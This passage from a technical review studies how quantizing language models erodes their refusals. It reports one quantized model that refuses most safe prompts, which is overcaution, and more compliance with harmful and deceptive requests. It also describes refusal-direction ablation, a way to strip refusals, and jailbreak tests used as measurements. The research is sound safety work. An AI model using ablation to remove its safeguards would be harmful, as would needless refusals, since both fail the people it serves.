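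Mistral's perplexity was only 1.03 times the original, so a perplexity check would have missed the problem. Qwen's damage went well beyond lost refusals. At 6 bits, its perplexity was already 1,803 times the original, which the same check would have caught, and its score on a test of following instructions had fallen from 69.5% to 16.8%.

Some models stopped refusing some harmful requests and began refusing more harmless ones. With a 2-bit cache, Yi-1.5-9B complied with 54.9% of the unsafe XSTest prompts it had originally refused, and its refusals of safe prompts rose from 2.0% to 85.2%. The model had become worse at distinguishing safe prompts from unsafe ones, as expected from the example with channel A, though damage this severe could have other causes.

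The problem also occurs outside experimental settings. In vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, Qwen lost 30.3% of its refusals with one of the standard 8-bit floating-point cache formats and 7.1% with a more precise 8-bit format.

Quantizing only the keys caused at least 76% of the damage in eight of the nine models that Xu and colleagues studied most closely. Rounding error was also 4 to 87 times larger in the keys than in the values.

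### Per-channel reduction

Xu and colleagues then developed a procedure for choosing a repair:

1. Quantize the cache of one layer at a time to 3 bits, leaving the other layers at 16, and find the layer where this flips the most refusals to compliance. This scan needs at least 50 prompts.
2. Count how many other layers also flip a substantial share of refusals when quantized alone.
3. Quantize the most sensitive layer in two ways, with one step for all channels and with a separate step for each, and calculate the per-channel reduction (PCR).
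4. Choose a repair based on the PCR and the number of sensitive layers.

The definition of PCR is

PCR = 1 − (flip rate with separate steps) / (flip rate with a shared step)

A PCR of 100% means that separate steps prevent every flip, and a PCR of 0% means that they make no difference. If PCR is above 70%, the procedure recommends a separate step for each group of 64 channels. Below 30%, it recommends keeping the most sensitive layers at 16 bits. Between 30% and 70%, it recommends doing both.

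Xu and colleagues connect this measure to outliers with a short derivation. Mean squared rounding error is proportional to the square of the range that a step has to cover. Let R be the range of the widest channel and R_c the range of a channel that refusal depends on. Separate steps then reduce the mean squared error in the refusal channels by the fraction

1 − (average of R_c²) / R²

In the two-channel example, channel A has a range of 1.2 and channel B has a range of 40. The formula gives 99.9% if refusal depends on A and 0% if it depends on B. The measured PCR counts flipped refusals instead of squared errors, so it should rise and fall with the formula's result but may not equal it.

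Twenty prompts are usually enough to calculate PCR once the scan has found the right layer. PCR predicts which repair will work, but not which models will lose refusals. Gemma, for example, has a PCR of 100%, but it loses almost none of its refusals at 3 bits and almost all of them at 2 bits.

The table shows the share of AdvBench refusals lost with different repairs.

| Model | PCR | Cache bits | No repair | Groups of 64 channels | First two layers at 16 bits |
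|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 54.5% | 4 | 90.3% | 88.2% | 1.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.0% | 4 | 0.8% | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 76.9% | 4 | 15.2% | 7.3% | 10.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100% | 2 | 92.0% | 2.7% | 79.2% |

Gemma is much like the example where refusal depends on A. Smaller groups restored nearly all its refusals at the same number of bits per value, with about 3% more memory for the extra scales. In Qwen, smaller groups hardly helped, but protecting the first two layers restored almost all refusals and made the cache 7% larger.

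It is less clear that Qwen's refusals depend on its outlier channels. Separate steps still prevented more than half of the flips at its most sensitive layer, and no model in the study had a PCR below 50%. KIVI, which gives every key channel its own step, also cut Qwen's loss at 4 bits from 90.3% to 13.8%. Such a large benefit seems hard to reconcile with the idea that sharing a step doesn't harm Qwen's refusals. Xu and colleagues suggest that 4 bits are enough to preserve even the outlier channels when each has its own step. At 2 bits, KIVI reduced the loss only from 80.2% to 62.1%.

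PCR correctly predicted whether a repair would help on 200 new prompts for all ten models tested, but a rule that always predicted improvement would have done as well with KIVI, because finer steps nearly always help and KIVI never increased the loss in any model. PCR was less successful at predicting how much a repair would help. DeepSeek-7B has a PCR of 87.5%, yet at 2 bits KIVI prevented only 22% of its losses, about the same share as in Qwen.

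The recommended repairs don't always follow the procedure, either. Qwen and Yi-1.5-9B have similar PCRs (54.5% and 50%), and under the rule each should get both repairs combined. Xu and colleagues instead used protected layers alone for Qwen and groups of 64 alone for Yi. Both choices worked, but PCR could not have been the basis for choosing a different repair for each model.

Some PCR values depend on very few replies. Quantizing Gemma's most sensitive layer flipped 5.4% of its refusals in a set of 63 prompts, which is at most three replies. Xu and colleagues held back OLMo-2 to test the finished procedure. A set of 20 prompts produced no flips in that model, so they needed the full set of 63 to get a PCR, which was 100%. Groups of 64 then prevented 97.2% of the losses.

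Xu and colleagues also suggest why perplexity can miss lost refusals. If the features behind refusal carry only 1% of the average signal energy per dimension, the same rounding noise is 100 times larger relative to them. They assume such a small share in their derivation rather than measuring it.

They also treat rounding as symmetric random noise added to a refusal score, where the model stops refusing if the score falls below zero. This noise could flip at most half of the refusals, because a positive score plus symmetric noise stays positive at least half the time. Losses above 90% must therefore have another cause, such as an error that shifts the scores of most harmful prompts in the same direction.

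### Refusal after rotation

Rotation tests outlier removal more directly than smaller groups do, since it changes the distribution of values without changing the number of steps. Xu and colleagues applied a Hadamard rotation to each attention head's keys and values before rounding them, as QuaRot does. The table gives the share of AdvBench refusals lost.

| Model | PCR | 4 bits | 4 bits, rotated | 2 bits | 2 bits, rotated |
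|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 54.5% | 90.3% | 78.6% | 80.2% | 92.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.0% | 0.8% | 1.0% | 58.1% | 42.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 76.9% | 15.2% | 10.7% | 80.2% | 47.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 91.7% | 0.0% |

Gemma's result is the best evidence that removing outliers can protect refusal. Rotating the cache cut the loss of refusals from 91.7% to zero, with the same number of bits and the same model weights. With rotation, Mistral and Llama kept substantially more refusals at 2 bits. At 4 bits the benefit was modest, partly because Llama and Gemma had lost almost no refusals without it.

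Xu and colleagues attribute Qwen's worse result at 2 bits to rotation, which they say dilutes the outlier channels that carry the model's safety signal. Rotation alone doesn't change the model's output, so any harm must come from rounding the rotated values, which moves some of the error from ordinary channels into the outlier channels.

A small example shows how this could happen. Suppose refusal depends on an outlier of 20, and the channel next to it holds an 8. A signed 2-bit grid has only three values, here −20, 0 and 20. Without rotation, the pair (20, 8) becomes (20, 0), so the outlier is preserved exactly. A Hadamard rotation first turns the pair into (19.8, 8.5). Rounding gives (19.8, 0), and rotating back gives (14, 14), so the value that refusal depends on has fallen by 30%. At 4 bits, the same rotation preserves both numbers. Rotation likewise helps Qwen at 4 bits and hurts it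 at 2.

However, the Qwen result is weak evidence for this mechanism. Rounding had badly damaged the model well before 2 bits, and without rotation it lost fewer refusals at 2 bits than at 4. Changes between such damaged versions may have little to do with where refusal is represented. The agreement between PCR and rotation is also based on only four models.

### Rotation with 4-bit weights and activations

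Wee and colleagues tested rotation on models with both weights and activations quantized to 4 bits. Their method, Contrastive Alignment Quantization (CAQ), builds on OSTQuant, which learns rotations and scaling factors together. The safety figures in the table are accuracy on SafetyBench, the multiple-choice test described earlier. All quantized versions used GPTQ for the final rounding.

| Version | Llama-3.1-8B perplexity | Safety | Llama-2-7B perplexity | Safety | Qwen2-7B perplexity | Safety |
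|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit chat model | 7.23 | 62.6 | 6.94 | 50.0 | 7.60 | 69.4 |
| GPTQ alone | 60.80 | 36.6 | 3,251 | 35.7 | 5,025 | 36.9 |
| QuaRot | 8.81 | 54.8 | 7.67 | 47.1 | 8.43 | 65.2 |
| SpinQuant | 8.57 | 54.9 | 7.68 | 48.2 | 8.41 | 65.6 |
| OSTQuant | 8.29 | 57.5 | 7.28 | 48.9 | 8.18 | 66.5 |
| CAQ | 8.41 | 60.1 | 7.56 | 49.7 | 8.23 | 66.8 |

QuaRot prevented 70% to 87% of the safety loss that GPTQ alone caused. But GPTQ alone had made these models nearly useless, and they were probably mostly guessing, since they all scored about 36. QuaRot's rotation restored their general ability to answer questions, which also raised their scores on the safety questions.

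Comparing OSTQuant with CAQ suggests that there are ways to reduce the remaining safety loss besides better outlier removal. Both use the same kinds of rotation and scaling, but CAQ chooses them with a loss function that also takes the pretrained model into account. On Llama-3.1-8B, CAQ scored 2.6 points higher than OSTQuant on safety, with slightly worse perplexity. The safety gains on the other two models were under one point.

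SafetyBench doesn't measure refusal directly, and Wee and colleagues report how often AdvBench attacks succeeded only for Qwen2-7B, so refusal remains unmeasured for most of the rotated models in the table. On Qwen2-7B, CAQ did best on both SafetyBench and AdvBench, while the other methods did worse on at least one. A model can therefore recognize unsafe content about as well as before and still be easier to attack.

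### The refusal direction

The two-channel example puts refusal in one channel, but in a real model it is probably spread over many. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found a way to locate it. They recorded a model's hidden states while it read 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, and subtracted one average from the other:

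r = (mean for harmful instructions) − (mean for harmless instructions)

They calculated this difference at every layer and at each of the last few tokens before the reply, then kept the one that best switched refusal on and off. This is called the refusal direction.

To test whether refusal depends on this direction, they removed it from every hidden state x:

x_new = x − (r̂ · x) r̂

where r̂ is r scaled to length 1. In 13 chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, this sharply reduced refusals of harmful requests. Adding r to the hidden states had the opposite effect, and one model then refused to list the health benefits of yoga. Later work suggests that one direction is not the whole story. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) finds a separate direction for each set of prompts that call for refusal and studies how much they overlap.

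*Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Chhabra and Khalili, 2025) tested whether compression changes the refusal direction by measuring its cosine similarity to the original, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. In chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, the similarity was at least 0.99 after quantization with LLM.int8() or AWQ. After pruning, which sets the least important weights to zero, it ranged from 0.34 to 0.90.

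They conclude that quantized models stay safe because the direction survives, but their attack results cover only the pruned models, and they cite earlier studies for the claim that quantization does little harm. They also give a compression rate of 50% for every method, which for a 16-bit model would mean 8 bits per weight, so the result may not hold for 4-bit copies.

Even among the pruned models, changes in the direction predicted lost safety poorly. One pruned Llama-2 had a similarity of only 0.35, yet attacks that append an optimized string to the request succeeded 13% of the time, up from 9% before pruning. A pruned Llama-3 had a similarity of 0.90, but the success rate of the same attacks rose from 1% to 13%.

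There is a simple reason why the refusal direction can survive while refusals disappear. Suppose rounding adds the same error e to every hidden state. The new difference between the averages is

(mean for harmful + e) − (mean for harmless + e) = r

so the direction is exactly unchanged. But if e points away from refusal, every prompt moves toward compliance, and harmful requests that the model only narrowly refused may now get an answer. Cosine similarity can't detect such a shift because the subtraction cancels it.

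Measuring the shift along the refusal direction seems more promising. Xu and colleagues found that rounding error pushed 8.2 times more strongly along this direction in a model with a low PCR than in one with a high PCR. But that comparison covers only two models, and Kaya found similar shifts in quantized copies whose refusals had not changed.

### Altering massive activations

Researchers have also tested safety after changing how a model uses its massive activations. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces WeMask, which acts on the token with the massive activation, usually the first one. Before an attention block processes that token, WeMask zeroes the token's coordinates that have the largest normalization weights.

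Shi and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on data about helpful and harmless replies, then compared versions with and without masking. SORRY-Bench measures how often a model fulfills harmful requests, so a lower score is better. On XSTest a higher score is better, and they attribute the gains mainly to less overcautious refusal.

| Version | Coordinates masked | SORRY-Bench | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
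| No masking | 0% | 3.18 | 66.22 |
| Masking only after fine-tuning | 70% | 2.74 | 74.00 |
| Masking only after fine-tuning | 100% | 3.04 | 79.78 |
| Masking during fine-tuning | 70% | 1.71 | 70.59 |
| Masking during fine-tuning | 100% | 10.45 | 69.63 |

Most of these changes left refusal of harmful requests intact or slightly improved it. The exception was a model fine-tuned with every coordinate masked, which fulfilled about three times as many harmful requests. For the safety tests, Shi and colleagues applied the mask at only one layer, so the token could still influence attention elsewhere.

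The experiment suggests that refusal in this model doesn't depend on the exact contents of its massive activation. That is encouraging for methods that prevent massive activations, but Shi and colleagues didn't quantize the model or study masking during pretraining. A model that refuses well at 16 bits after masking could still lose those refusals when quantized.

### Limits of the comparison with training

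Rotation is applied to a finished model, after pretraining and safety training have set the features behind refusal, which can be in outlier channels. A model trained without outliers has to represent refusal without those channels. Rotation experiments can't show whether that representation would be easier or harder to preserve during quantization.

Refusal could be easier to preserve in a model trained without outliers, because no outlier would force a coarse step on the features that refusal depends on. But large values survive coarse rounding better than small ones. In the two-channel example, a signal of 20 or −20 in channel B survives even 2-bit rounding. If training without outliers replaced it with a smaller signal among many values of similar size, 2-bit rounding might preserve that signal less well.

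Training can also change how errors grow from layer to layer, as it did in Vlassis and colleagues' Muon models. A model trained without outliers could therefore lose more refusals than a rotated model with the same rounding error in each layer.

These experiments are least informative about the weight-only files that most people download. Xu and colleagues rounded only the cache, and Wee and colleagues rounded activations as well as weights. With a weight-only file, the cache stays at 16 bits unless the user quantizes it, so the main way outliers damaged Gemma's refusals doesn't apply.

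## Whether refusal loss follows perplexity loss

Most studies of quantization-friendly training measure perplexity or benchmark accuracy. Comparisons across models and file formats show that refusal often doesn't change in step with those measures, so they don't reliably show how well a quantized model refuses. Within one model, though, refusal shifts more as the rounding error grows, which is a reason to expect some benefit from training that reduces the error.

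### Lost refusals with stable text quality

Kadadekar measured text quality and refusal in 51 versions of six models, the largest with about 7 billion parameters. Six versions, at 16 bits or the highest precision available, served as references. The rest were 34 GGUF files at 2 to 8 bits, five AWQ models and six GPTQ models. The quality measures included BERTScore, which rates how closely a reply matches a reference text in meaning.

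A version counted as a hidden failure if its quality fell by no more than 2 points while its refusal rate fell by at least 10. Nine versions met both conditions, and a tenth, the 2-bit Mistral, narrowly missed. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

| Model | Format | BERTScore | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | GPTQ | +8.49 | −68.18 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AWQ | +8.27 | −61.82 |
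| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.21 | −55.45 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AWQ | −0.83 | −22.73 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GPTQ | 0.00 | −20.91 |
| Mistral-7B | AWQ | −1.46 | −15.91 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Q3_K_S (3-bit GGUF) | +0.98 | −13.64 |
| Mistral-7B | GPTQ | −0.26 | −12.27 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Q2_K (2-bit GGUF) | +2.39 | −12.27 |
| Mistral-7B | Q2_K | −2.12 | −11.36 |

The first nine would have passed a check of text quality alone. The gains of 8 points probably don't mean that rounding improved the smallest Llama's writing, since a change in the length or style of its replies could also raise the score.

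Kadadekar also had a language model judge the replies, and the losses were somewhat smaller by its labels. The largest change in judged refusal was 56.82 points for AWQ, 51.36 for GPTQ, 16.36 for Q2_K and 8.18 for Q3_K_S. Files in Q4_K_M, a popular 4-bit GGUF format, changed judged refusal by at most 2.73 points. By the judge's labels, the Q3_K_S case in the table would fall below the 10-point threshold. Kadadekar reports that all ten cases stayed in the same category after relabeling by a second model, Claude Sonnet 4.

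Some of the gap between the scores may come from how the models phrased their refusals. In versions that refused less, the remaining refusals tended to have more varied openings, which a search for stock phrases can miss. For the Q4_K_M version of Mistral-7B, phrase matching and the judge gave refusal rates 65.45 points apart. Phrasing can't explain most of the largest losses, because the judge also found drops of more than 50 points.

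In these data, no single rule predicts refusal from quality across models. Kadadekar correlated each quality measure with each safety measure, 36 pairs in all, and every pair had a positive correlation in some models and a negative one in others. Each correlation was computed from only a handful of formats, so the individual values are imprecise.

In 17 of the versions, Kadadekar labeled a neuron as safety-associated if it was among the 5% in its layer whose activity differed most between harmful and harmless prompts. Rounding error was 1.39 times as large in these neurons as in the others. This difference could make rounding damage refusal in particular, but the ratio was about the same in versions that kept their refusals as in those that lost them. The refusal direction also stayed close to the original, with a cosine similarity above 0.97 in every version, including those that lost the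 most refusals.

### Opposite shifts in two models

Kaya tested three chat models to see whether such changes come from a build's specific rounding error or from any disturbance of the same size. The first measurement gave the model a harmful request and the first eight tokens of a compliant reply, then recorded how often it continued with harmful content. The second used 400 jailbreak prompts, which are worded to get around refusals, and the model wrote the reply from the beginning. The table shows the change at 4 bits in percentage points, and positive numbers mean more compliance.

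| Measurement | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant opening supplied | +6.2 | 0.0 | −1.6 |
| Jailbreak prompts | −2.3 | −10.3 | +3.8 |

Only two of these changes were statistically significant, and they went in opposite directions. Qwen2.5-3B continued with harmful content on 24.2% of requests, up from 18.0%. Llama-3.2-3B fulfilled 34.8% of the jailbreak prompts, down from 45.0%. The 8-bit builds, which served as a control, showed no significant change in either case.

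Quantizing Llama-3.2-3B to 4 bits did not make it better at recognizing harm. The 4-bit build also refused 5.7 percentage points more of the harmless requests worded like jailbreaks, while its refusal rate on plainly worded safe requests barely changed.

Kaya measured general damage as the drop, in nats per token, in the log-likelihood each build assigned to the original model's replies to 200 harmless prompts. A drop of 0.1 nats raises perplexity by about 10.5%. The next table compares this drop with the change in compliance, measured with the supplied opening for Qwen2.5-3B and the jailbreak prompts for Llama-3.2-3B. Q4_K_M ran in different software, so its likelihood isn't comparable.

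| Build | Qwen2.5-3B loss | Compliance | Llama-3.2-3B loss | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 0.000 | +0.7 | 0.000 | −1.3 |
| 4-bit, plain rounding | 0.144 | +6.2 | 0.038 | −10.3 |
| AWQ | 0.080 | +4.8 | 0.032 | +1.0 |
| GPTQ | 9.335 | excluded | 0.043 | −5.2 |
| MXFP4 | 0.265 | −0.7 | 0.069 | −16.0 |
| Q4_K_M | not comparable | −1.2 | not comparable | +2.5 |

Apart from the failed GPTQ build, MXFP4 reduced Qwen2.5-3B's likelihood the most but didn't significantly change its compliance. AWQ reduced the model's likelihood by little more than half as much as plain rounding did, but shifted compliance by nearly the same amount. Llama-3.2-3B lost less likelihood than Qwen2.5-3B with every 4-bit method, yet had the largest compliance shifts. A likelihood check can still detect a broken file. The GPTQ build of Qwen2.5-3B had a perplexity more than 10,000 times the original's, and Kaya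 left it out of the analysis.

The two studies agree about Q4_K_M, which did not significantly change refusal in either of the models Kaya tested it on. Its extra bits don't fully explain this, because another build of Qwen2.5-3B also used 5 bits per weight, counting the scales, but shifted 4.1 points toward compliance.

Kadadekar and Kaya found different effects from AWQ and GPTQ, even for the same model. Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ versions of Llama-3.2-3B refused over 20 points less often. In Kaya's study, the AWQ version showed no significant change and the GPTQ version complied less. The studies used different prompts and different software to make the files, so the quantization method's name alone isn't enough to predict its effect on refusal.

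### Changing the size and sign of the error

If W is the original weights and E is the rounding error, the quantized model has weights W + E. Kaya built altered copies by changing E and storing the resulting weights at 16 bits. For example, if rounding changes three weights by 0.010, −0.004 and 0.002, a mirrored copy changes them by −0.010, 0.004 and −0.002. A shuffled copy assigns the original three changes to different weights. Other copies replaced E with random noise of the same overall size, or scaled E to half or twice its real size.

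For each model, Kaya made three shuffled copies and three with random noise. Their average change in compliance was +0.4 points for Qwen2.5-3B and −1.1 for Llama-3.2-3B, neither clearly different from zero. Scaling the real error had a much more regular effect:

| Error added | Qwen2.5-3B loss | Compliance | Llama-3.2-3B loss | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −E (mirrored) | 0.131 | −3.0 | 0.061 | +3.7 |
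| ½E | 0.033 | +2.7 | 0.005 | −5.8 |
| E (the real build) | 0.144 | +6.2 | 0.038 | −10.3 |
| 2E | 0.855 | +10.7 | 0.224 | −17.8 |

At half the real error, Llama-3.2-3B's perplexity rose by only about 0.5%, which would pass most checks. But its compliance had already fallen by 5.8 points, more than half of the full shift.

Likelihood and refusal respond differently because the original weights are close to a minimum for one and not for the other. The original model wrote the test replies, so its own weights are already nearly the best ones for predicting them. Near a minimum, the loss grows with the square of the error. Nothing places the refusal rate at a minimum or maximum, so it can change in proportion to the error. If a is the factor that multiplies E, then for small errors

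likelihood loss ≈ k₁ · a²

change in compliance ≈ k₂ · a

where k₁ and k₂ are constants for a given model and error pattern. The first formula predicts that halving the error should cut Qwen2.5-3B's likelihood loss from 0.144 to 0.036, and Kaya measured 0.033. It also predicts that the mirrored error should raise the loss, while the second formula predicts that the change in compliance should reverse. Both predictions hold in both models, although neither mirrored shift is significant by itself. At twice the error the loss rose almost sixfold instead of fourfold, so the approximation is already failing there. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) also uses a second-order expansion of the loss to explain how a model's divergence from its original relates to its changed decisions.

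Refusal shifted less when the quantization error was smaller, so training methods that shrink the error should help preserve it. But the same formulas imply that halving the error removes three quarters of the likelihood loss but only half of the change in refusal. If so, perplexity results will make a method look more protective of refusal than it is.

Methods that flatten the loss without shrinking the rounding error may help refusal even less. A high learning rate or sharpness-aware minimization lowers the curvature of the text loss, which determines k₁, but may not change k₂. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues even found larger rounding errors at higher learning rates.

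### New weights, new errors

Kaya scaled a fixed error pattern, but retraining changes the weights and therefore the pattern. A model trained to quantize well would have a different error, not just a smaller one, and that error might push refusal in the opposite direction or hardly affect it.

The random copies roughly show what an unrelated pattern can do. In Qwen2.5-3B, their effects ranged from −2.5 to +2.7 points, which is within measurement error. In Llama-3.2-3B, they ranged from −7.3 to +6.5, and three of the six were individually distinguishable from zero. An average near zero is therefore weak evidence that the effect on any particular build will be small. If these effects also scale with the size of the error, halving the error would halve the range of likely effects but would not determine their direction.

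The evidence that the exact pattern matters is weaker for Llama-3.2-3B than for Qwen2.5-3B. Llama's three shuffled copies averaged −4.8 points, nearly half of the real shift. MXFP4 also moved Llama further in the same direction as plain rounding, although the two methods' errors were almost unrelated (cosine similarity 0.07). Llama may have a general tendency to refuse more when its weights contain errors of this kind. Six random copies and one mirrored copy per model are too few to determine how much of the shift that tendency explains.

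### Narrow and wide decision margins

Rounding changes some behaviors more than others partly because some decisions are closer to reversing. Suppose m measures how strongly a model favors refusing a request over answering it. The model refuses when m is positive and answers when m is negative, so rounding reverses the decision only if it changes the sign of m.

*QuantiBias* (2026) treats the change in the margin as random, with an average of zero and a standard deviation σ proportional to 2^(−b), where b is the number of bits. Removing one bit then doubles σ. The probability that a refusal with margin m becomes an answer is Φ(−m/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If σ is 0.5 at 4 bits, the formula gives:

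| Margin | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16% | 31% | 40% |
| 1 | 2.3% | 16% | 31% |
| 2 | 0.003% | 2.3% | 16% |

*QuantiBias* uses this account to explain why refusal stayed intact in its experiments while bias in open-ended answers worsened at lower precision. If the models refused by a wide margin but avoided biased statements by a narrow one, the same noise would make their answers more biased without weakening refusal.

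Several studies have found that quantization mostly changes decisions on which the original model was unsure. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) found that quantized models mostly changed their answers to multiple-choice questions when the top two options had been close. About as many answers changed from wrong to right as from right to wrong. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) found the same pattern in Clef-flash, a model that makes decisions. Questions on which the original was less than 70% confident made up 16.3% of the test but 90% of the decisions that Q4_K_M reversed. Even an NVFP4 build reversed only 11 of the 18,125 decisions on which the original was at least 90% confident.

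The same may be true of refusals. Kaya cites work by Razan and Shivam (2026) on the first token of replies, in which 4-bit rounding broke the refusals that were weakest in the original model. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026) found that quantized agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools, mostly made the same mistakes as their originals but more often, and only 0.18% of the failures were new. If the 16-bit model occasionally answers a prompt that it usually refuses, a quantized build may well answer it more often.

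Results also depend on how many close decisions a test contains. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) studied a small model that makes a decision in a single pass. The margin was below 1 for 4% of decisions on data like its training data and for 59% on public test sets, where rounding also reversed more decisions. A model might likewise show almost no change on a refusal test of blatantly harmful requests but shift noticeably on ambiguous ones.

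Random noise alone doesn't fit Kaya's results. A fuller model lets rounding lower every margin by a common amount δ and add separate noise to each. The change in the share of requests answered is then approximately

ρ(0) · δ + ½ · ρ′(0) · (δ² + σ²)

where ρ(0) is the density of requests with a margin of zero and ρ′(0) is the slope of that density. Mirroring the error reverses δ, so the first term changes sign and the second doesn't. Half the difference between the real and mirrored results estimates the first term, and half their sum estimates the second. For Qwen2.5-3B these are +4.6 and +1.6 points, and for Llama-3.2-3B they are −7.0 and −3.3. Most of each shift therefore looks like a common push on many requests at once.

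Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama (2026) propose a different pattern. According to *Sirius-Tiamat*, they found in 16 language models that quantization roughly turns a margin m into c · m + b, with c usually below 1, and that this fit predicts how many decisions change. A positive c below 1 can't reverse a decision by itself, but it brings every margin closer to zero, where an offset or a little noise can reverse the decision. *Sirius-Tiamat* didn't find this shrinkage in its own small model. At 4 bits, c was 1.01 and b was −0.43, so the change was almost entirely a shift common to all margins. Chat models may differ from that model, but both patterns would make refusals with small margins the first to be lost.

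Some evidence suggests that handling outliers preserves margins, the gaps between a model's two most likely answers. In *HiFA4* (2026), 4-bit attention narrowed these margins, even on questions the model still answered correctly. Suppressing outliers in the attention keys and correcting the normalization together widened them again. The tests measured truthfulness and common sense, so they don't show whether refusal margins also recover.

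### Stereotypes and deception

Chat models learn other kinds of restraint besides refusal, and perplexity is an unreliable guide to those too. In *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, Rath and Maliakkal (2026) used 12,148 questions about people. None of the questions gives enough information to answer it, so the right choice is always "unknown". The researchers asked each question five times and selected those on which the 16-bit model never chose the stereotyped answer. The table shows how many of these received at least one stereotyped answer after quantization.

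| Model | Perplexity at 4 bits | Newly biased | Perplexity at 3 bits | Newly biased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +3.96% | 2.2% | +27.5% | 6.0% |
| Mistral-7B | +2.80% | 5.6% | +10.2% | 17.7% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | +10.5% | 3.4% | +83.3% | 21.1% |

Within each model, perplexity and bias both rose as precision fell, but this relation did not hold between models. Mistral-7B had the smallest increase in perplexity at both bit widths, yet at 3 bits its share of newly biased questions was about three times that of Qwen2.5-7B.

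This way of counting exaggerates the effect slightly, because five more runs of the original model would also produce a few stereotyped answers. The rate was 0.1% to 0.9% in the 8-bit models, which suggests that chance accounts for little of the 4-bit result. Questions that had always received a stereotyped answer received one less often at 3 bits, but the stereotyped share across all questions still rose from 17.5% to 24.2%.

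Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026) compared several abilities of Qwen3-4B in *Jagged Robustness*. The first two columns below measure usefulness, and the last two how often the model went along with deceptive or harmful requests.

| Version | Explicit instructions followed | Everyday requests fulfilled | Deceptive requests | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 83.33% | 66.00% | 42.67% | 14.67% |
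| 8-bit | 80.33% | 62.67% | 47.00% | 13.33% |
| AWQ | 77.67% | 62.33% | 45.33% | 11.00% |
| 4-bit | 82.33% | 57.67% | 53.67% | 19.00% |

The plain 4-bit version followed explicit instructions almost as well as the original but complied with deceptive requests far more often. AWQ weakened instruction-following the most and slightly lowered compliance with harmful requests.

Each figure comes from one run on 300 prompts. Harmful compliance rose by 13 replies at 4 bits, which could be chance. Kaya found a similar increase of 3.8 points on the same benchmark in a related version of the model, so a small real effect is plausible. The increase for deceptive requests was 33 replies, which is harder to attribute to chance.

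In the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, harmful compliance rose from 56.67% to 77.56% at 4 bits. But incoherent replies also rose, from 3% to 42%, and the score on a coding test fell from 41.46% to 9.15%, so anyone running an ordinary quality check would have rejected the 4-bit version.

### Noise in refusal tests

Small changes in refusal are hard to measure because a model's replies to the same prompt vary between runs. When Kaya ran the same 16-bit model twice with random sampling, the judged outcome differed on 15.1% of prompts for Qwen2.5-3B and 18.9% for Llama-3.2-3B. Between a 16-bit run and a 4-bit run, these figures rose only to 18.1% and 19.4%.

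The number of changed outcomes determines how large a shift must be to distinguish it from chance. Suppose both versions answer the same n prompts, x of them change from refusal to compliance, and y change the other way. The shift is (x − y) / n, and if the two directions are equally likely, its standard error is about √(x + y) / n. For Llama-3.2-3B's 400 jailbreak prompts, x was 13 and y was 54, which gives a shift of −10.3 points with a standard error of 2.0, well beyond chance. With only 100 prompts and the same share of changes, the standard error would be 4.1 points, and even an 8-point shift would be borderline.

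Choosing the most striking of several test results adds another source of error. On an initial set of 200 jailbreak prompts, Qwen3-4B's 4-bit build complied 10.0 points more often than the original. On the 400 new prompts, the difference shrank to 3.8 points and was no longer significant after correction for multiple tests.

Automated judges mainly make the size of an effect uncertain. In the test with supplied openings, Kaya's judge labeled 21.1% of Qwen2.5-3B's replies as harmful, and human labels gave 38.3%. Replies stopped after 128 tokens, and the judge often counted a reply only if it contained harmful content, while the human labels also counted replies that had clearly begun to provide it. The shift was 6.2 points by the judge's labels and 19.4 points by the human labels (95% interval 6.0 to 33.4). Kaya was the only annotator, though the labeling page didn't show which build had written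 each reply.

The judge was also a 4-bit model, which could add errors. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) examined reward models, which score replies so that developers can compare them. For one of them, 4-bit rounding reversed 3.99% of choices between two replies but changed overall accuracy by only 0.03 points. Kaya used the same judge for every build, so the judge's mistakes would create a false difference between builds only if they affected one build's replies more than another's.

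All four studies that measured refusal or bias in detail used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. They show that refusal and text quality don't always decline together in small models, but they can't establish how often the two diverge in large ones.

### Losses in weight-only builds

Coarse rounding of activations changed refusal when Xu and colleagues quantized the attention cache, but it can't have caused the changes in Kadadekar's and Kaya's tests, where only the weights were quantized. Training that suppresses activation outliers would address the losses in those two tests only indirectly.

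An outlier can still matter in a weight-only build, because it multiplies the error in the weight it meets. If the weights' errors are e_i and the activations are x_i, the error in the layer's output is Σ e_i x_i. When the errors are independent, with mean zero and variance v, the expected squared error is

v · Σ x_i²

This comes to 4v both for the activations (2, 0, 0, 0) and for (1, 1, 1, 1), which has no outlier. Many transformer layers take activations that normalization has rescaled to a fixed length, so Σ x_i² is the same with or without outliers. Removing the outliers then spreads the error over more weights without reducing the expected total. This may be one reason the penalties of Nrusimha and colleagues and of Liang and colleagues helped so little when only the weights were rounded. Outliers even help AWQ, which can remove much of the error by protecting the few weights they multiply.

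This calculation leaves out the separate learned scale that normalization layers often apply to each channel, as well as the layers whose inputs are not normalized. It also leaves out changes to the weights, which a change in training may make easier or harder to round.

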